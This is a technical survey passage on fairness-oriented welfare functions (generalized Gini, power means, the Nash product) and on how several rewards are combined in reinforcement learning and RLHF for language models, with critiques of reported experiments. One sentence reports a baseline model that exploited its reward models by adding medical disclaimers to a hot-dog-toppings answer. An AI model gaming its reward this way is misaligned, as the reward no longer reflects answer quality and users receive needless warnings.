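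Tu and colleagues suggest dividing unlike participants into a few types, such as drivers of large and small taxis, but leave open how to balance welfare between the types. The GGF is one way to do this. Assigning roles at random within a type never lowers the GGF, so a planner can consider only policies that treat members of the same type alike. This leaves one distinct score per type instead of one per person. The planner still has to maximize a GGF of those scores, counting each once for every member of its type, and the rank weights matter again.

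The symmetry result is of little use when the components are criteria. Punctuality and comfort, for example, are not interchangeable, because money spent on one does not have the same effect as money spent on the other.

### Adjusting a policy while it is in use

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* does not require symmetry. It starts with a policy trained on the plain sum and leaves it unchanged. A second network, the critic, adjusts the policy's action probabilities at each step. The critic sees the current state and the rewards accrued so far on each objective. For every possible action, it predicts how much the GGF of the accrued rewards will rise by the end of the run, assuming that the original policy chooses all later actions. The new probabilities are proportional to

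original probability × exp(λ × critic's prediction).

Setting λ to 0 gives the original policy, and a larger λ gives more influence to the critic.

For example, suppose the accrued rewards are (10, 2) with one step left, and the rank weights are 2/3 and 1/3. One action adds a point to the first objective and raises the GGF by 1/3, while another adds a point to the second and raises it by 2/3. If the original policy takes these actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, setting λ to 3 changes them to 0.77 and 0.23. If the accrued rewards were (2, 10) instead, the first action would help the weaker objective, and its probability would rise from 0.9 to 0.96.

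The formula maximizes the predicted GGF while keeping the new probabilities within a set distance of the old ones. It is therefore a single step of improvement on the original policy and is not guaranteed to reach the best one. The critic undervalues the first steps of a long plan if the original policy would not follow the plan to the end. Multiplication also can't introduce an action that the original policy never takes, and an action with a probability near zero stays rare unless the factor is very large.

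In the experiments, the method rescales the critic's predictions at each step to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two actions, this turns any two unequal predictions into 1 and −1. A trivial difference in the GGF then shifts the probabilities as much as a large one, unlike in the original formula.

The saving in training is moderate. The critic trained for 500,000 steps, half as many as the policies it adjusted. An operator can change λ at any time, but new rank weights require a new critic. The new critic can reuse the recorded runs, since the program can recalculate the GGF at every step.

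### Which average the critic improves

The critic's training reward at each step is the increase in the GGF of the rewards accumulated so far. Because the GGF starts at zero, these increases add up to the GGF of the final totals. The critic therefore learns to predict the expected GGF of the final totals. But the paper's stated goal is the GGF of the expected totals, and its proof treats the two as equal.

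They can favour different actions. If one action leads to a certain (4, 4) and another to the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the critic pushes the policy towards the certain result, although the toss is better under the stated goal. The method makes sense as a way to raise the average welfare, and the two goals agree whenever chance does not change which objective is worse off. (The printed training rule also discounts later increases in the GGF, so they add up to the final GGF only if the discount factor is 1.)

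### The test with four crops

In one of the paper's tests, a learner moves around a 10-by-10 grid and harvests apples, melons, berries and wheat from separate patches. Melons are worth more than wheat but regrow more slowly. The table compares three versions of each algorithm, averaged over runs. The paper gives the total, the worst crop and the best crop, and subtraction gives the other two.

| Policy | Total | Worst crop | Middle two together | Best crop |
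|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard | 700 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 700 |
| PPO, adjusted | 804 | 0.03 | 81 | 724 |
| PPO, trained on the GGF | 483 | 52 | 228 | 203 |
| A2C, standard | 600 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 600 |
| A2C, adjusted | 695 | 0.02 | 70 | 625 |
| A2C, trained on the GGF | 614 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 613 |
| DQN, standard | 530 | 0.09 | 24 | 506 |
| DQN, adjusted | 639 | 0.22 | 65 | 574 |
| DQN, trained on the GGF | 619 | 0.05 | 60 | 559 |

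The paper calls the adjusted policies both fair and efficient. They are more efficient than the standard ones but hard to call fair, because the worst crop yields almost nothing and one crop still provides 90% of the total. Most of PPO's gain went to the middle two crops. Only PPO trained on the GGF harvested a meaningful amount of every crop, and its total was 31% lower than standard PPO's.

The rank weights determine whether that loss is worthwhile. With halving weights, the GGF of the average harvests is about 47 for standard PPO. It is between 59 and 64 for adjusted PPO and between 79 and 87 for PPO trained on the GGF, depending on how the middle two crops divide their share. The adjustment therefore improves on standard PPO, but by less than training on the GGF does. With equal weights, adjusted PPO would be the best of the three.

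Surprisingly, the adjustment for balance raised the total. Standard PPO had evidently not found the best way to harvest, since a policy with the highest possible total could not have improved on it. Some of the gain may come from correcting this weakness, so a better-trained policy might gain less.

Training on the GGF did not always produce balanced results either. A2C trained on the GGF was as unbalanced as standard A2C, and DQN trained on it was nearly as unbalanced as standard DQN. A learner that almost never reaches a patch gets little information about how to harvest it, however much weight the GGF gives to that crop. The comparison may also favour the adjusted policies, because the researchers tuned the standard algorithms for these tasks but took the settings for the GGF versions from the 2020 paper.

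The paper's measure of inequality, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), is hard to use here. Standard PPO gets its whole harvest from one of four crops, which gives a coefficient of at least 1.7, but the paper's table lists 1.0. The harvests themselves are easier to interpret.

### Where adjustment works better

The adjusted policies did much better in the conservation task with sea otters and abalone. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, they had the most equal populations and the highest minimum population of all the methods, with competitive totals. Adjusted DQN was more balanced than DQN trained on the GGF and had a higher GGF score.

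A third test, with three resources in a maze of four rooms, gave results closer to those of the crop test. The adjustment reduced PPO's best resource from 263 to 208 and raised the middle one from about 27 to 88, but the worst rose only from 0.03 to 0.22. PPO trained on the GGF raised the worst to 57 and lost 3% of the total.

The difference probably comes from how many steps it takes to help the worst objective. In the conservation task, the learner can protect the scarcer species with a single decision, such as stopping poachers. In the other two tasks, it has to walk to a distant patch or room, and the critic predicts the value of the first step as if the original policy will take over afterward. If that policy turns back, the critic predicts almost no benefit from the first step. The tasks also differ in their number of objectives, so these tests do not prove this explanation.

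Before training a critic, an operator can check for this problem in the original policy's recorded runs. If some runs do reasonably well on the weakest objective, the adjustment can make the choices made in those runs more common. If none do, as with standard PPO and the fourth crop, training a new policy on the GGF is more promising, though this can also fail, as it did with A2C.

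## Smooth alternatives, and the combining of rewards in language models

Rank weights are one way to favour low scores. Another, which needs no sorting, is to apply the same concave function to every score and add up the results. The function's slope falls as the score rises, so an extra point counts for more on a low score than on a high one.

### Power means and the Nash product

A sum of transformed scores has the form f(s₁) + … + f(sₙ), where f is increasing and concave. The best-known examples are the power means. For positive scores, the power mean with exponent p is

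Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the scores. Economists call that product the Nash product, or Nash social welfare, and it ranks options in the same order as the sum of the logarithms of the scores. As p approaches minus infinity, the power mean approaches the worst score. Fan and colleagues note that the transfer principle holds for every p below 1.

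| p | A (1, 10, 10) | B (5, 5, 5) | C (4, 7, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 6.33 |
| 0 | 4.64 | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| −1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 5.79 |
| −10 | 1.12 | 5.00 | 4.46 |

Timetable C ranks first for p between about −4.35 and 0.62, A above that range and B below it. The exponent therefore works much like the parameter r in the single-parameter Gini family.

A third rule, named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, uses exponentials instead of powers. Its value is −(1/a) log(average of e^(−as)) for some positive a. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that Kolm's rule and the power means with exponents below 1 are concave, like the GGF.

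### How they differ from the GGF

| Property | GGF | Nash product | Other power means, p < 1 | Kolm's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smooth | Corners at ties | For positive scores | For positive scores | Everywhere |
| Accepts negative scores | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Same ranking if all scores are multiplied by a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same ranking if a constant is added to all scores | Yes | No | No | Yes |
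| Same ranking if one objective changes its unit | No | Yes | No | No |

If two options have the same score on an objective, that objective adds the same amount to both sums and can't affect which option wins, whereas a shared comfort score can under the GGF. The theorem of Deschamps and Gevers implies that a separable compromise has to give something up, as the middle rows show. With the Nash product, adding the same amount to every score can reverse the ranking. C beats A by 224 to 100, but if every score rises by 10, A wins by 4,400 to 4,284.

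Smoothness affects the trade-offs as well as the computation. Under the Nash product, the number of points on a second score that one point on the first is worth equals the second score divided by the first. In timetable C, a point of punctuality is worth 1.75 points of cheapness or 2 of comfort, and these rates change gradually as the scores change. The rates depend on the size of the gap between scores, which answers Creedy's objection to rank weights.

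In the hospital example, the budget is 100 and the tenth patient is 100 times as expensive to help as the others. A GGF gives that patient either nothing or full equality with the others, while power means allow anything in between.

| p | Spent on the tenth patient | Tenth patient's benefit | Benefit of each other patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 11.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| −1 | 52.6 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
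| Towards −∞ | 91.7 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The GGF is better for a planner who wants exact equality. When the two villages share a fund of 10, and benefits cost 1.5 times as much in the second village, every GGF with a first weight above 0.6 gives (4, 4). The Nash product splits the money evenly, giving benefits of (5, 3.33), and p = −1 gives about (4.49, 3.67). No finite exponent gives (4, 4), because a smooth rule always scores some slightly unequal split with a larger total above the equal one.

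Both approaches can pick a balanced option that no weighted sum would. Fan and colleagues motivate their work with a choice between (10, 0) and (4, 4), where the Nash product is 0 for the first and 16 for the second. Each approach can also reach solutions that the other can't. Among (4, 4), (0, 10) and (2, 6.5), no GGF ranks the third option first, but power means with p between about 0.61 and 0.78 do. Conversely, Do and Usunier showed that the GGF can produce every Lorenz-efficient ranking policy, which adjusting a few exponents cannot do.

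### Zeros, negative scores and units

The Nash product can combine scores measured in different units. Take the earlier options (8, 0.5) and (4, 0.9), where the second score is a share. Their products are 4 and 3.6, and writing the shares as percentages changes these to 400 and 360, so the first option ranks higher either way. Fan and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because nobody has to tune the relative scales of the rewards. The ranking still depends on where each score's zero is set. Adding 10 to punctuality alone puts A first under the Nash product, as it does under the GGF.

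The Nash product is zero if any score is zero, so it ranks (0, 10, 10) level with (0, 0, 0). Two negative scores also multiply to a positive number. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) therefore assumes that expected rewards are never negative. This is reasonable in its example of a clinical trial, where doctors have already screened out treatments that do harm on average.

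A common fix is to add a small constant ε to every score, but the winner can then depend on the size of ε. The product becomes ε(10 + ε) for (0, 10) and (1 + ε)² for (1, 1), so (0, 10) wins whenever ε exceeds 1/8. The Nash product is also very sensitive to errors in scores near zero. If A's punctuality falls from 1 to 0.5, its Nash product halves, while its GGF with halving weights falls by only 2/7.

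Bargaining theory measures gains from what each party gets if the talks fail, which is a less arbitrary zero. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, build on this idea to judge sets of solutions for parties with different objectives, such as a regulator and a company planning drone routes. They prove that their score, based on a Nash product, satisfies four axioms, including a preference for balanced gains.

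### Several rewards for one response

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the model it started as. If there are separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, or for different groups of people, each response gets several scores, which the developer usually combines into one number with a weighted sum.

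Comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores. Its zero is therefore arbitrary, so a product of raw rewards would mean little, and someone has to choose any threshold. As of December 2026, no published work appears to train a language model with the GGF or any other ordered weighted average, apart from extreme cases such as the plain average and the minimum.

In an early experiment, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used a reward model to predict how much each participant would agree with each candidate response, then combined the predictions with a welfare function to choose a candidate. When people rated the chosen responses, agreement did not clearly differ between the sum, an egalitarian rule and the Nash product. The paper's partial explanation is that even the sum raised the lowest agreement scores,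 so the three rules tended to favour the same candidates.

### Making low rewards count more

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues transform a reward before adding it to the others. They multiply any shortfall below a threshold by a penalty factor and apply a concave function above the threshold. With their settings, a harmlessness reward r becomes 2r if it is negative and log(1 + r) if it is positive, while the helpfulness reward is unchanged.

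For example, suppose one response has a helpfulness reward of 4 and a harmlessness reward of −2, and another has 1 on both. Their plain sums are equal. After the transformation, the first response gets 0 and the second gets 1.69.

The Inada conditions in economics inspired the transformation. Under these conditions, the first units of a good are extremely valuable and later ones hardly matter. The transformation meets them only in part, because it is a straight line below the threshold. It also treats the two objectives differently, which no GGF can do.

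The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a model with two billion parameters, on Anthropic's public data of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. The baseline used the same model and data but with the plain sum of the two rewards. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the responses. The table's preference rate counts a tie as half a win, while its win rate excludes ties.

| Change to the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness: preference rate | Win rate | Helpfulness: preference rate | Win rate |
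|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Logarithm above zero only | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Doubling below zero only | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The 75% win rate overstates the effect because it excludes ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. The judge found the new model more harmless in about 34% of all comparisons and less harmless in about 11%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the heavier penalty. Doubling the negative rewards without changing the positive ones gave a slightly better average preference rate than the full transformation, while the logarithm alone produced a model that kept avoiding questions.

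The baseline was also weak. It had learned to exploit the reward models, and added medical disclaimers to an answer about hot-dog toppings. Maura-Rivero and colleagues searched for good settings for the transformation but left the baseline's weights equal. Their experiment is good evidence against an equally weighted sum, but more weight on harmlessness might have closed part of the gap.

### The preferences of different countries

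Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared ways to combine rewards from different groups. "Federated" means that each group keeps its data and sends only its rewards to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which supplied 2,554 multiple-choice questions. Gemma-2-2B had to predict how people would divide among the answers, or rank the answers by popularity. Each country's reward measured how close the model came to that country's opinions. The targets were another model's predictions of those opinions, not the survey results.

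The server used the average reward, the minimum, the maximum or an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries with lower past scores. If one country's past score is 0.1 lower than another's, it gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. If the rewards are similar across countries, the rule switches to the average.

The table gives results for the ranking task. The model was trained and tested on the Borda score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for placing the most popular answers correctly. The fairness index is 1 when all countries have the same score. The researchers had trained the starting model on preferences averaged over the whole population.

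| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average and the most equal scores, but the plain average did best for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but the paper's table lists that figure as the average score. Training on the minimum reward did not produce the highest minimum score, possibly because it learns from only one country's reward for each response. The gaps are small, and the paper does not report how much scores varied between runs.

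In the prediction task, the rules were harder to tell apart. With cosine similarity, one of the reward measures, all four rules produced the same average distance from the countries' opinions (0.05) and the same distance for the worst-served country (0.06). The adaptive rule may hardly have differed from the plain average, because it switches to that average at a fairness index of 0.9 and the starting model was already at 0.97.

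Its formula also does not by itself protect the country with the lower reward. It takes the logarithm of the average of e^(weight × reward), which is convex in the rewards. If two countries each have a weight of 0.5, uneven rewards of (0, 1) score 0.28, higher than the 0.25 for even rewards of (0.5, 0.5). Any protection comes from how the weights change over time, much as in the bandit method of Do and colleagues, which takes its weights from a running average.

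*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), a follow-up, raises the switching point to 0.99 so that the adaptive rule stays active for most of training. It adds American demographic groups and two more models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. The adaptive rule improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging, and gave a higher overall score than taking the minimum in most configurations.

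Welfare functions can also guide which data to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a weighted sum of transformed group utilities to choose whose preferences to ask for on a limited budget, and the weights let a planner give some groups priority. But the paper proves that, when the groups do not overlap and their requirements are jointly feasible, a sufficiently negative exponent gives the same max-min allocation whether or not the weights are equal. A planner who wants both priorities and strong protection for the worst-off group therefore has to keep the exponent moderate.

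### The geometric mean of user and model welfare

In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model with the reward √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. Both are scores the researchers define, not measures of experience. Half of U is answer quality, and the rest rewards short, quick responses. L combines scores for quality, length and following a set reasoning format, in which the model estimates how each type of reply would benefit both sides. The researchers chose this geometric mean because it is zero if either U or L is zero.

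They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety prompts, and compared the result with models trained on U alone, on L alone, and on an equally weighted sum.

| Test set | √(UL): trained on the sum | Trained on √(UL) | Mean of U and L: trained on the sum | Trained on √(UL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.426 | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.514 |
| Writing | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 0.609 |
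| Ambiguous questions | 0.701 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.736 |
| Safety | 0.682 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.723 |

The paper reports an average gain of 7.2% in √(UL) over the best baseline, but √(UL) is what the new model was trained to maximize. More surprisingly, the last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures for U and L, show that the model trained on the geometric mean also scores higher on the sum than the model trained on the sum, on all four test sets. The sum-trained model had evidently not found the best policy for its objective, so the experiment cannot show whether the gain came from a better objective or from easier or luckier training.

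Answer quality also improved, from 0.419 to 0.498 in mathematics and from 0.910 to 0.923 on ambiguous questions. The safety scores are harder to interpret, because a helpful redirection scores higher than a plain refusal in the paper's description but lower in its printed instructions to the judge. In a small user study, three people gave the new model an average of 4.15 out of 5, against 3.73 for a model trained only on example answers. The study did not include the model trained on the sum, so it does not compare the two rules.

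### When changing the rule is not enough

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine methods of combining objectives, including a weighted sum, a smoothed version of maximin and a method based on Nash bargaining. The models had to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, conciseness and clarity improved under eight of the nine methods while accuracy fell from its peak, and the ninth method failed to learn. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the weighted sum improved some objectives while accuracy fell, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

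Lu and Jiang explain the failure with a covariance law. A small training step improves an objective if, among the model's own responses, those with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that objective. Suppose half of the responses are short, clear and wrong, with scores of (0, 1, 1) for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and the other half are long, unclear and correct, with scores of (1, 0, 0). The wrong answers have a sum of 2 and the correct ones a sum of 1, so training on the sum makes the model less accurate.

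No anonymous rule that respects dominance would favour the correct answers here, because it would rank (1, 0, 0) equal to (0, 0, 1), and (0, 1, 1) above both. If accuracy matters most, the developer has to give more weight to accuracy specifically.

Lu and Jiang's method starts from a weighted sum and raises an objective's weight only when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, its final accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the fixed weighted sum. Accuracy still fell by 0.101 from its peak, compared with 0.149 with fixed weights.
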